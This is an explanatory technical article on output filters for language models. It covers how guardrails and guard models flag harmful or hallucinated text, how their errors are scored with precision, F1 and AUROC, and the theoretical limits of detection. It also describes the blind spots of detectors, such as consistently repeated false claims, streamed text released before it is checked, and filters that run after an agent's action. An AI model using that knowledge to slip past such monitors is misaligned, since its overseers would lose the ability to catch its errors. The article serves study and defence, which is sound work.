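# Output filters for language models: how much hallucinated and harmful text detectors catch, and what gets past them

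## What an output filter does and how its errors are counted

An output filter is software that checks the text a language model produces and blocks, replaces or adds a warning to any text that fails the check. Companies that build products on language models, the programs behind chatbots, use these filters because the models sometimes write false, dangerous or abusive text. Vendors mostly sell the filters as "guardrails", a word that also covers checks on what the user types.

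An output filter combines a detector, which labels text as acceptable or not, with an action that depends on the label. The detector can make two kinds of error: letting bad text through and flagging text that was fine. Much of the research on filters consists of counting these errors and combining the counts into a score. How they are combined matters because, under one of the most widely used measures, a detector with fixed error rates can score 0.84 out of 1 on one set of answers and 0.24 on another.

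### One answer from prompt to screen

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot what it costs to keep a checking account. The bank's software passes the question to a language model along with the bank's fee schedule, which gives a charge of $10 a month. (The schedule is an example from AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, part of the documentation that Amazon's cloud business publishes for its filtering service.)

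An input check examines the customer's question. If the question breaks one of the bank's rules, the customer gets a prewritten refusal and the service discards anything the model has produced, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. An input check can stop a request for bomb-making instructions, but it can't catch a wrong fee in the model's answer because it doesn't see the answer.

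The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a streaming filter checks the text during this process. The system in *PGuard* (2026) can score the text after every token. ResponseGuard, the detector in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), rereads the answer so far at the end of each sentence, and generation stops once the estimated probability of harm passes a set level. Depending on the product, the customer may already have read the opening words by then. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes one mode that holds each chunk of text until the check finishes, and another that releases chunks immediately and checks them in the background.

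A post-hoc filter checks an answer after the model has finished writing it. If the model has written that the account is free, a detector can then compare that claim with the fee schedule. Amazon's service leaves an answer unchanged if it passes and replaces it with a blocked message if it fails. A bank pays nothing for the model when its filter blocks a question, but it does pay when the filter blocks an answer, because the model has already generated it.

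Blocking is optional. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also describes masking, which replaces personal details with tags such as {NAME}, and a detect mode, which only records what the detector found. Detect mode doesn't change the detector's accuracy, but the customer still sees any error it catches, such as a wrong fee.

Human review, if there is any, comes last. Staff can read flagged answers before release, which suits a letter better than a live chat, or go through logged answers afterwards. People are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to have an automatic stage reduce the number of answers they read. Some companies arrange their software in the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes using small, fast classifiers to pick out text on sensitive subjects such as biology and self-harm, and a slower reasoning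 model to review that text. The classifiers can raise some false alarms, which the reasoning model can clear, but they have to miss very little because it reviews only what they pick out.

A chatbot that can also take actions needs checks in more places. Microsoft lists four for its own service: the user's input, the tool call the model proposes, the content the tool returns, and the final output. If the bank's assistant can also move money, a filter on its final message runs after the transfer.

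### False text and harmful text

Hallucination detectors look for text that is false or lacks support in a source, while guard models look for text that is harmful under a written policy. A product that must catch both kinds of text needs both kinds of detector, because accurate instructions for making a nerve agent contain no hallucination, and an incorrect account fee doesn't violate an ordinary safety policy.

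Hallucinations can be factuality errors or faithfulness errors. A factuality error is a false claim about the world, such as "The capital of Japan is London", regardless of what documents the model was given. A faithfulness error departs from the source the model was supposed to use, even if the claim is true. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a model that writes "water is odorless" when its source passage says that water has a smell. If the model had repeated the passage's claim instead, it would have made a factuality error.

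The evidence a detector needs depends on whether it checks faithfulness or factuality. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of tests for hallucination detectors, defines faithfulness as support from the supplied or retrieved text and factuality as consistency with world knowledge at a given time. A detector that only compares an answer with a fee schedule will pass an answer that copies an outdated fee from it. Usage varies, however. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) takes the distinction from Maynez and colleagues but notes that other researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing. A published "factuality" score may therefore measure faithfulness.

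OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a source-checking detector. A developer uploads reference documents, and a language model searches them for the factual claims in an answer. It flags the answer if the documents contradict a claim or fail to support it, but does not check opinions or questions. When the model returns garbled output, the tool reports the answer as not flagged, so a failed check looks like a clean answer to anyone counting errors.

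Guard models judge text against a policy rather than against documents. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists eight kinds of harmful output in its policy, including instructions for violence, encouragement of self-harm, disclosure of personal data and copyright violation. A ninth category, attempts to talk the model out of its rules, applies only to users' prompts. The guard model labels text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". An answer that explains in detail how to build a weapon would be unsafe, while text is controversial if its harm depends on context or on who is judging. A strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe and a loose mode treats it as safe, so the same guard model can produce two different error counts on the same answers.

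Guard models also differ in how they learn or receive the policy. A traditional classifier, as OpenAI explains, learns it indirectly, from thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the policy as input along with the text to classify, so a developer can change the rules by editing a document. A third option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to do the grading. Researchers call this an LLM judge, and it can check for hallucinations or harm.

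### Four counts

To test a detector, researchers need a set of answers already labeled as bad or acceptable, usually by human annotators. As in a medical test, "positive" means bad. Each answer falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP) are bad answers that the detector flags, false negatives (FN) are bad answers that it misses, false positives (FP) are acceptable answers that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are acceptable answers that it leaves alone. Belikova and Rykov note that some tests count single claims or stretches of text instead of whole answers. The formulas stay the same, but the numbers then describe those claims or stretches of text.

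Recall is the share of bad answers that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are bad. Prevalence, written $p$ below, is the share of all answers in the set that are bad, so it does not depend on the detector.

F1 folds precision and recall into one number by taking their harmonic mean, an average that sits close to the lower of the two. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, write it directly in terms of the counts:

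$$F1 = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{recall}}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 does not count true negatives, so a detector gets no direct credit for leaving good answers alone. The score also changes if the tester treats "acceptable" as the positive class. Macro F1 deals with this by computing F1 for each class and averaging the two.

### The same detector at two prevalences

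If a detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 checks 10,000 answers, half of them bad, it flags 4,000 of the 5,000 bad answers and 500 of the 5,000 good ones. Of its 4,500 flags, 4,000 are correct.

Now suppose that only 2% of the answers are bad, as they might be in a product with an accurate model. The detector flags 160 of the 200 bad answers and 980 of the 9,800 good ones. It tells good from bad as well as before, but about six of every seven flags are now false alarms.

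| Measure | Formula | 50% bad | 2% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Macro F1 | mean of the F1 for bad and the F1 for acceptable | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all answers | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Accuracy goes up as the detector becomes less useful. A detector that flagged nothing would do better still on the second set, with 0.98.

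The fall in precision follows from a formula that *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) builds into its expression for F1. With $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{Rp}{Rp + F(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless $F$ is also very small. To regain a precision of 0.89 at 2% prevalence with the same recall, the detector above would need a false positive rate of about 0.2% instead of 10%.

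This matters because test builders often choose the mix of good and bad statements themselves instead of matching the prevalence in real traffic. The test set that OpenAI describes for its hallucination check has 150 bad statements and 150 acceptable ones. There are good reasons for this balance (with 2% bad statements, 300 items would contain six), but the resulting precision figures apply to traffic in which half the statements are bad. An operator can work out precision and F1 for a product from recall (R), the false positive rate (F) and an estimate of the product's own prevalence. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) gives a version of F1 that does not depend on prevalence, $2R/(R + F + 1)$, which equals the F1 on a balanced test. For this detector it is 0.84.

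### Thresholds and AUROC

Many detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging text. In OpenAI's hallucination check, a high score means something is probably wrong. The documentation advises starting at 0.7, raising the threshold to 0.8 or 0.9 to avoid borderline flags, and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler errors. Amazon's grounding check measures how well the source supports the answer and blocks anything that scores below the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore blocks more, and AWS does not allow a setting of 1 because it would block all content. A threshold of 0.9 is lenient in OpenAI's tool but strict in Amazon's.

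Moving the threshold so that the detector flags more text can raise recall and can raise the false positive rate, and it can lower neither. Figures such as 0.80 and 0.10 therefore describe a detector at one setting. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all the settings together. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half:

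$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{bad}} > s_{\text{good}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{bad}} = s_{\text{good}})$$

Here $s$ is the score for how likely an answer is to be bad. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) notes that AUROC, unlike F1 and precision, does not depend on the share of positives. This makes it more stable from one test to the next, but it also means AUROC does not reveal the problem in the example above. If that detector gave only a yes or a no, its AUROC would be 0.85 at both prevalences, even though most of its flags are wrong at the lower one.

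The threshold that gives the best F1 may not make a sensible filter. Lipton and his co-authors prove that if a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best F1 it can reach. For a detector whose best F1 is 0.24, that means flagging any answer with at least a 12% chance of being bad. Few operators would want to block an answer that is 88% likely to be fine, unless letting a bad one through would be very harmful.

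### The score for flagging everything

The crudest possible detector flags every answer without reading it. Its recall is 1, since it misses nothing, and its precision equals the prevalence, since the flagged answers are simply all the answers. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives the same end point for any detector whose threshold drops low enough. Putting the two values into the formula for F1 gives

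$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A filter that flags every item has an F1 score of 0.67 on a test where half the items are bad, 0.89 where 80% are bad, and 0.04 where 2% are bad.

No strategy that ignores the text has a higher expected F1 than flagging every answer. Lipton and colleagues prove this for a detector that gives every item the same score. Suppose $pn$ of the $n$ answers in a test are bad and the detector flags $c$ answers at random. On average, $pc$ of the flags are correct, so the expected F1 is $2pc/(pn + c)$. This increases with $c$ and is highest when $c = n$. On a balanced test, flagging a random half gives an expected F1 of 0.50, and flagging everything gives 0.67.

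An F1 of 0.70 on a balanced test is only 0.03 above the score of a detector that flags everything. The F1 of 0.24 in the worked example is lower, but it is six times its baseline. Macro F1 is harder to inflate by flagging everything, because such a detector scores zero on the acceptable class. Its macro F1 on a balanced test is therefore only 0.33.

### Two meanings of "ceiling"

"F1 ceiling" can refer to two quantities. One is the observed ceiling, the best F1 that any tested detector has reached on a given test by a given date. A better detector can raise it.

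The attainable ceiling is the F1 that a perfect detector would score on that test. It falls below 1 because annotators make mistakes, and the test counts a correct verdict as an error wherever the label is wrong. If annotators mislabel 5% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones on a balanced test, a perfect detector scores 0.95. A detector could score higher, but only by reproducing the annotators' mistakes. *TamilEOT* (2026), a paper on detecting when a telephone caller has finished speaking, notes that accuracy much above that of its own labels "would mean agreeing with labeller error".

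Researchers often treat the rate at which two annotators agree as the ceiling on a model's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) argue that this is a mistake in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. For example, if two annotators are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). A perfect detector would agree with each annotator 90% of the time.

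The gap between the observed and attainable ceilings shows how much more improvement a test can measure. If the attainable ceiling is 0.95 and the observed one is 0.80, the test could still show that a new detector is better. Once the observed ceiling reaches 0.94, it would be hard to tell whether a higher score came from better detection or from closer imitation of the annotators.

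## What theory says about the limits of detection

Wrong labels limit the score a detector can earn on a test, but other theoretical work examines whether a detector can work at all. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that a detector that learns only from true statements often cannot tell whether a language model ever produces false ones, but that it can if it also sees false statements labelled as false. Both results hold in an idealised setting and do not give the recall or F1 of a real filter.

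### The detection game

The setting is a game between a detector and an adversary. It starts from a list of possible worlds, each a set of statements that would be true together. The adversary picks one world, $K$, as the real one. The detector knows the list but not which world is real. The adversary also picks a set $G$ of everything the language model can output. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$.

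In each round the adversary shows the detector one statement from $K$. The adversary chooses the order and may repeat statements, but every statement in $K$ has to appear eventually. The detector can then ask a finite number of questions about whether a statement belongs to $G$ or to one of the worlds on the list. Finally it guesses whether the model hallucinates, and it is never told whether the guess is right. The detector succeeds "in the limit" if, whatever the adversary picks, its guesses are all correct after some finite number of rounds. It doesn't have to know when that happens.

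Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the game with whole numbers in place of statements. World $i$ contains the multiples of $i$. If $K$ is the set of even numbers, a model that outputs the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, while a model that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because 3 and 9 are odd.

A detector can succeed in this version by using the smallest number received so far as its guess for $i$. Suppose the even numbers arrive in the order 12, 8, 30, 16, 2. The guess changes from 12 to 8 in round two and to 2 in round five, where it stays. In round $t$ the detector checks whether any number from 1 to $t$ is in $G$ but is not a multiple of its current guess. For the model that outputs multiples of 4, it raises a false alarm in round four, because 4 is not a multiple of 8, and is right from round five onwards. For the model that outputs multiples of 3, it is right from round three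 onwards. The paper's claim that no detector exists for this collection of worlds is therefore wrong under its own criterion, although the theorem does not depend on the example.

### Why true statements can fall short

According to the theorem, a detector that succeeds in the limit exists exactly when the collection of worlds is identifiable in the limit, meaning that some learner, shown the same stream of true statements, eventually settles on the right world. E. Mark Gold introduced identification in the limit in 1967, partly as a model of how children learn a language from hearing correct sentences. In 1980, Dana Angluin showed that it is possible exactly when each world has a "tell-tale", a finite set of its statements that no smaller world within it fully contains. The number $i$ alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of $i$, because any world that contains $i$ also contains all its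 multiples.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, give a simple collection of possible worlds that can't be identified in the limit. One world contains all the integers, and each of the others contains all the integers except one. If each integer stands for a statement on an infinite list, then either every statement is true or exactly one is false. The world in which every statement is true has no tell-tale, because any finite set of true statements also fits a world whose one false statement hasn't come up yet.

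The adversary's strategy in their proof also defeats a hallucination detector. Suppose the model outputs everything on the list, so it hallucinates if any item is false. The adversary shows the items in order but holds one back. The detector must eventually announce a hallucination, or it would be wrong if that item were false. The adversary then shows the first item that has not yet appeared, holds back a new one, and continues. If this goes on forever, every item appears, so everything on the list is true and the model never hallucinated, yet the detector has announced a hallucination infinitely many times.

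The proof that detection and identification are equally hard shows how to build a detector from a learner and a learner from a detector. Given a learner that identifies the true world $K$, a detector can check a growing list of statements for any that the model outputs and the learner's current guess excludes. In the other direction, a learner can use true statements to discard any world that lacks one of them, but these statements can never rule out a world that contains all of $K$ and more. The learner therefore gives each remaining world to the detector as if it were a language model's output. A world that is too large contains statements outside $K$, so the detector eventually reports hallucination. The learner picks the first world on its list that passes both checks.

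Few collections pass Angluin's test. Charikar and colleagues describe Gold's results as ruling out essentially every interesting collection that contains an infinite language, including the regular languages, which are among the simplest in computer science. Producing true statements is much easier. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner that sees only true examples can eventually output only new true ones. A model could therefore learn to stop hallucinating even when no detector trained on the same data could confirm that it had.

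Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes detection as "provably impossible when the detector can learn only from correct examples". This omits the condition on the collection, since correct examples are enough for the multiples.

### What labelled falsehoods add

In a second version of the game, the adversary shows every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. Detection then becomes possible for every countable collection. The detector raises an alarm when it sees a statement that is labeled "false" and that the model can output. Because every statement eventually appears, the detector catches any model that can output a false statement, and it never raises an alarm for a model that can't.

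Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert feedback, and negative examples in particular, is "fundamentally necessary" for detection. They see this as support for training methods that use human ratings. But the detector in their proof doesn't generalise from its examples. It waits until one of the model's own false statements appears in the labelled stream, which works only because the stream eventually covers every statement. Real training sets are finite and contain few of a model's future answers. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs.

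*Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju, 2026) also avoids the need for negative examples, by giving the learner true examples with annotations. Each annotation assigns a colour to every opening stretch of a string, under a rule that depends on the language the string comes from. Whenever one language is contained in another, their rules disagree on some string in the smaller one, so the learner can eventually reject a candidate that is too large. For an alphabet of $k$ characters, $k+1$ colours are enough to make every countable collection of languages identifiable. Since any identifier can be turned into a detector, a detector could work without labelled falsehoods here too. However, the learner has to know the colouring rule for every candidate language, and ordinary text doesn't come with such annotations.

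A learner may also be able to get negative examples without experts. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026), a study of text generation, describes a learner that starts with a guess so much broader than the true language that almost anything drawn from it at random is false. The learner treats those samples as negative examples, narrows its guess and repeats. The method depends on the guess being far too broad, so it is a poor fit for a model that is mostly right.

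Even one mistake in the examples can prevent a learner from identifying what is false. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers the worlds in which exactly one item on a list is false. If the examples are all true statements, a learner can find the false item by always guessing the first one that has not appeared. If even one false statement may be included, it could be the item the learner is looking for, so every world could produce the same stream of examples. The learner can avoid this problem if each example is an unlabeled pair of one true and one false statement. Every correct pair then contains the false item, and the learner can find it by counting, even if a finite number of pairs are wrong. With clean data, however, true statements are more useful than pairs, because they let a learner identify every collection it could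 identify from pairs and some that it could not.

Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, extend the theory to harmful text. Their learner sees examples from a language and examples from a harmful set that may overlap with it, and has to work out which part of the language is safe. They prove that no learner can always do this. In the proof, an adversary waits for the learner to settle on the correct safe set and then reveals one more member of it as harmful. The learner fails because nothing ever confirms that a string is safe, since a string first shown as part of the language can later be shown as harmful. They instead blame the failure on the learner seeing only some of the negative examples, but every harmful string eventually appears in their construction. A guard model that receives a written policy has more information than this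 learner, because the policy describes harmful text in general terms.

### From the theorem to a working filter

The impossibility theorem is about detecting whether a model ever produces a false statement. Any chatbot that has already made a false statement meets that condition, so a detector that always answered yes would be right about all such chatbots. A filter has to judge one answer at a time, which can be easy even where the theorem rules out detection.

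Flagging false items can be much easier than determining whether a model ever produces one. For the list with at most one false item, suppose a filter flags only the first item that has not yet appeared among the true examples. If one item is false, the filter eventually flags that item and no other. If every item is true, it wrongly flags one item at a time and passes the rest. The filter makes almost no mistakes, even though no detector can determine whether the model ever errs. The impossibility result therefore puts no upper limit on a filter's recall or F1.

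The positive result is equally little comfort in practice, because success "in the limit" puts no bound on how long it takes. Learning can be faster when the examples are random rather than chosen by an adversary. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari show that if a collection is identifiable, the chance of a wrong guess can fall exponentially with the number of random examples. If it is not identifiable, no learner can guarantee that the chance of error shrinks to zero, even with random examples, so the impossibility is not due only to the order an adversary chooses.

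The game also leaves out prompts, although the truth of an answer can depend on the question. "It costs $10 a month" may be true of one bank account and false of another. Karbasi and colleagues expect their results to extend to models that answer prompts but leave the proof to future work. They also argue that a negative result in such a clean setting suggests that real detection is harder still. This is reasonable for noisy data and unclear cases, but the impossibility comes from requiring the detector to establish that the model will never make a single mistake, and no bank requires that of its chatbot's filter.

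A detector that checks answers against a source avoids much of the problem. The hard part of the game is working out which world is real. A detector with the bank's fee schedule already has the relevant facts and only has to compare the answer with them. It can still misread the schedule or miss a contradiction, but the theorem doesn't cover such errors.

A theory of error rates would be closer to what operators need. Karbasi and colleagues propose studying detectors that decide whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) develop a theory of error rates for generators. Their generator may keep making mistakes forever, as long as the long-run share of wrong outputs is at most $\beta$. For every $\beta$ above zero, they find a collection of languages that a generator can handle at that error rate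 but at no lower one. These collections are uncountable, so the theorem on detection does not cover them, and the results do not show how many of the wrong outputs a detector could find.

One common way to detect hallucination is to look for low model confidence. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) proves that this fails for a broad class of regression models when the training data contain strong spurious correlations, which are patterns that don't reflect a real connection. The model is then confident about cases outside its training data, so no fixed confidence threshold can separate them from the cases it was trained on. The paper's experiments with simple neural networks show the same trend. Detectors that check facts against an outside source do not have this weakness.

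Limited computing power also constrains detection. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models and some kinds of harm, no efficient filter outside the model can reliably tell harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones. The proof relies on cryptographic hardness assumptions. It shows only that such cases exist, so it doesn't estimate how often filters fail on ordinary traffic.

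### The ceiling that wrong labels set

The ceiling of 0.95 for 5% label errors holds only when the test has as many bad answers as good ones. When bad answers are rare, the same error rate lowers the ceiling much further.

Suppose that a share $p$ of $n$ answers is truly bad, and that annotators give each answer the wrong label with probability $e$, whatever the answer says. A perfect detector flags exactly the $pn$ bad answers. On average the labels confirm $pn(1-e)$ of these flags, which count as true positives, and contradict the other $pne$, which count as false positives. The detector passes all $(1-p)n$ good answers, but the labels call $(1-p)ne$ of them bad, and these count as false negatives. Ignoring chance variation, this gives

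$$\text{precision} = 1-e, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{p(1-e)}{p(1-e)+(1-p)e}$$

$$F1 = \frac{2p(1-e)}{2p(1-e)+e}$$

On a balanced test the last formula reduces to $1-e$, so 10% label errors give an F1 ceiling of 0.90. When only 2% of answers are bad, the ceiling is 0.66 even if just 2% of labels are wrong. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are bad, and annotators correctly label 196 of them, but they also label 196 of the 9,800 good answers as bad. Half of the answers labeled bad are therefore good, and because a perfect detector passes them, its measured recall is only 0.50.

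| Share of labels wrong | Ceiling at 50% bad | Ceiling at 10% bad | Ceiling at 2% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

To bring the F1 ceiling back to 0.95 at 2% prevalence, annotators could mislabel only about one answer in 500. Test builders therefore have another reason to use balanced sets, because a test that matched the prevalence in real traffic would need far more accurate labels for its F1 scores to be meaningful.

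Label errors also lower AUROC. When the labels are right, AUROC does not depend on prevalence, but with 2% of answers bad and 2% of labels wrong, a perfect detector's AUROC is about 0.75, compared with 0.98 on a balanced test with the same error rate. With enough label errors, a perfect detector can score lower than a useless one. At 2% prevalence with 20% of labels wrong, a perfect detector would have an F1 of 0.14, while one that flagged everything would have 0.35.

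### When label errors are not random

The derivation assumes that every answer is equally likely to get a wrong label. Real annotators may mislabel bad answers more often than good ones, or the reverse, and the difference matters when bad answers are rare. If 2% of answers are bad, the ceiling is 0.99 when annotators mislabel 2% of the bad answers and none of the good ones, but 0.67 when they mislabel 2% of the good answers and none of the bad ones. Unequal error rates can also lead researchers to choose the wrong detector, because the classifier that looks best on such labels is generally not the best on the true labels (*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, 2013).

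Label errors also tend to be more common in hard cases. For the telephone recordings in *TamilEOT*, the estimated accuracy of the labels was 97.1% overall, 99.3% where two automatic checks agreed, and 93.5% where they disagreed. The error rate was therefore about nine times as high on the disputed recordings, which made up 38% of the test. These estimates come from one listener's judgments of 197 clips, and three of those judgments turned out to be wrong. If hallucination tests follow the same pattern, two good detectors will differ mostly on the answers whose labels are least reliable.

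A detector can also reproduce errors more easily when they follow a pattern, and reproducing them would raise its score above the ceiling. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization* (2026) notes that when errors depend on the item, they may contain patterns a model can learn.

Automatic labeling can also introduce errors. Many tests of hallucination detectors have used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can be labeled a hallucination. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues compared ROUGE with human judgments and found that it had high recall but extremely low precision. When they rescored several established detectors with a measure closer to human judgment, performance fell by as much as 45.9%. The labeling errors had inflated the detectors' scores, whereas random errors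 would have lowered the scores of good detectors.

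## How hallucination detectors work and how they score on general tests

Hallucination detectors differ mainly in what they compare an answer with: a source document, another model's judgment, other answers from the same model, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or the model's internal activity. This choice affects how much a detector costs to run and which errors it can't detect. The best F1 score on TRIVIA+, a human-labeled test from *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), was 0.69. Newer models did well on some tests in late 2026, but on others they missed many errors or raised many false alarms.

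Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis, in *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*, reviewed 50 studies from 2023 to 2025, excluding methods that need a supplied source. The detectors in 34 studies read only the model's text, while those in the other 16 needed token probabilities or internal states, which companies rarely expose for their best models. Seventeen studies used an LLM judge, the most common technique.

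### Entailment checks

An entailment check splits an answer into sentences or single claims and passes each one, with a source text, to a classifier. The classifier estimates the probabilities that the source implies the claim, that it contradicts the claim, and that it does neither. The check flags the answer if any claim gets too little support. If a bank's chatbot writes "The account is free" and the fee schedule lists $10 a month, the probability of contradiction should be high. If there is no source, the detector can search the web or an encyclopedia for evidence on each claim.

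The classifiers are small and fast. One used in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 detectors, took about 0.05 seconds to compare an answer with five other short texts. It accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page, so a long source must be split.

An entailment check misses errors that are also in the source, such as an outdated fee. It also can't tell a false addition from a true one, as Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. If the source says only that Canberra is Australia's capital, the check flags both "founded in 1913" and "founded in 1813". This suits a bank that wants nothing in its answers beyond the fee schedule, but it causes false alarms if the aim is to find false statements.

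### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the answer, a written definition of a hallucination, usually the question and sometimes a source. It writes a verdict, often after some reasoning, and can add a probability. Each check takes one call to a large model. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-6-sol cost about 0.4 cents and took about two seconds per answer when it had a source to read. They also tested "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each without writing any text. These cost between 0.5% and 10% as much and took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

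A judge without a source relies on what it learned in training, so it will approve a misconception it shares with the model it is checking. This risk is greatest in self-evaluation, where the model grades its own answer and the detector uses the probability that the model assigns to "incorrect". A judge's instructions also affect how well it agrees with people. Valjakka and colleagues compared seven judges with human labels on 900 answers. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement improved when the prompt told the judge to look for false claims instead of claims missing from a short reference answer.

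### Sampling and consistency

SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, needs neither a source nor access to the model's internals. It assumes that a model will repeat a fact it knows but will vary the details of something it has made up. The detector puts the same question to the model $K$ more times, with some randomness in the choice of words. It then splits the original answer into sentences and uses an entailment classifier to estimate how strongly each new answer contradicts each sentence. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the score is

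$$s = \max_j \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{sample } k \text{ contradicts sentence } j)$$

The maximum means that one badly contradicted sentence is enough to flag a long answer.

Generating the extra answers makes this method slow. With five samples from a small Llama model, checking 100 answers took about 440 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for detectors that need no new text. SelfCheckGPT also misses a false claim if the model repeats it every time, because nothing contradicts it.

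### Uncertainty and semantic entropy

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The simplest uncertainty measure, perplexity, uses the probabilities $p_t$ of the $T$ tokens it actually wrote:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

High perplexity means that the model assigned its own text a low probability. Perplexity takes almost no compute to calculate, but it doesn't separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. For example, the model splits probability between "The account is free" and "There is no monthly fee" even though they mean the same thing.

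Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, tries to remove the doubt about wording. The detector samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each entails the other. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$ to get $p_c$, scaled so that the groups sum to 1, and computes

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and $\log K$ if $K$ equally likely answers all differ in meaning. The detector takes about as much compute as SelfCheckGPT and needs token probabilities unless it gives every sample equal weight.

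### One wrong answer through two detectors

Suppose the bank's chatbot has no fee schedule and answers "The account is free". It then answers the same question five more times. In three of those answers it says, in different words, that the account is free. In one of the other two it says the account costs $10 a month, and in the other it says $12.

Suppose SelfCheckGPT's classifier gives a contradiction probability of 0.95 when two answers disagree and 0.02 when they agree. The average over the five samples is then 0.39. For semantic entropy with equal weights, the three groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.95 out of a possible 1.61. Whether either detector flags the answer depends on its threshold.

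| First answer | Five further answers | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" (wrong) | 3 × free, $10, $12 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| "$10" (right) | 3 × free, $10, $12 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| "Free" (wrong) | 5 × free | 0.02 | 0 |

If the chatbot had given the right answer first, SelfCheckGPT would have rated it riskier than the wrong one, because four of the five samples contradict it. The semantic entropy would have stayed the same, because it depends only on the samples. Semantic entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the question, which is a useful warning but doesn't show whether a particular answer is wrong.

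If the chatbot consistently answers that the account is free, both detectors score that wrong answer near their minimum. An entailment check against the fee schedule would still catch the error.

### Probes on internal states

As a model writes, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate the probability that an answer is false. To build one, researchers have the model answer many questions, save the hidden states, label each answer as true or false, and train the classifier to predict the labels from the hidden states. SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023, uses a small neural network as the classifier. In Li and colleagues' tests, SAPLMA scored an answer in under a millisecond, since the model computes the hidden states anyway.

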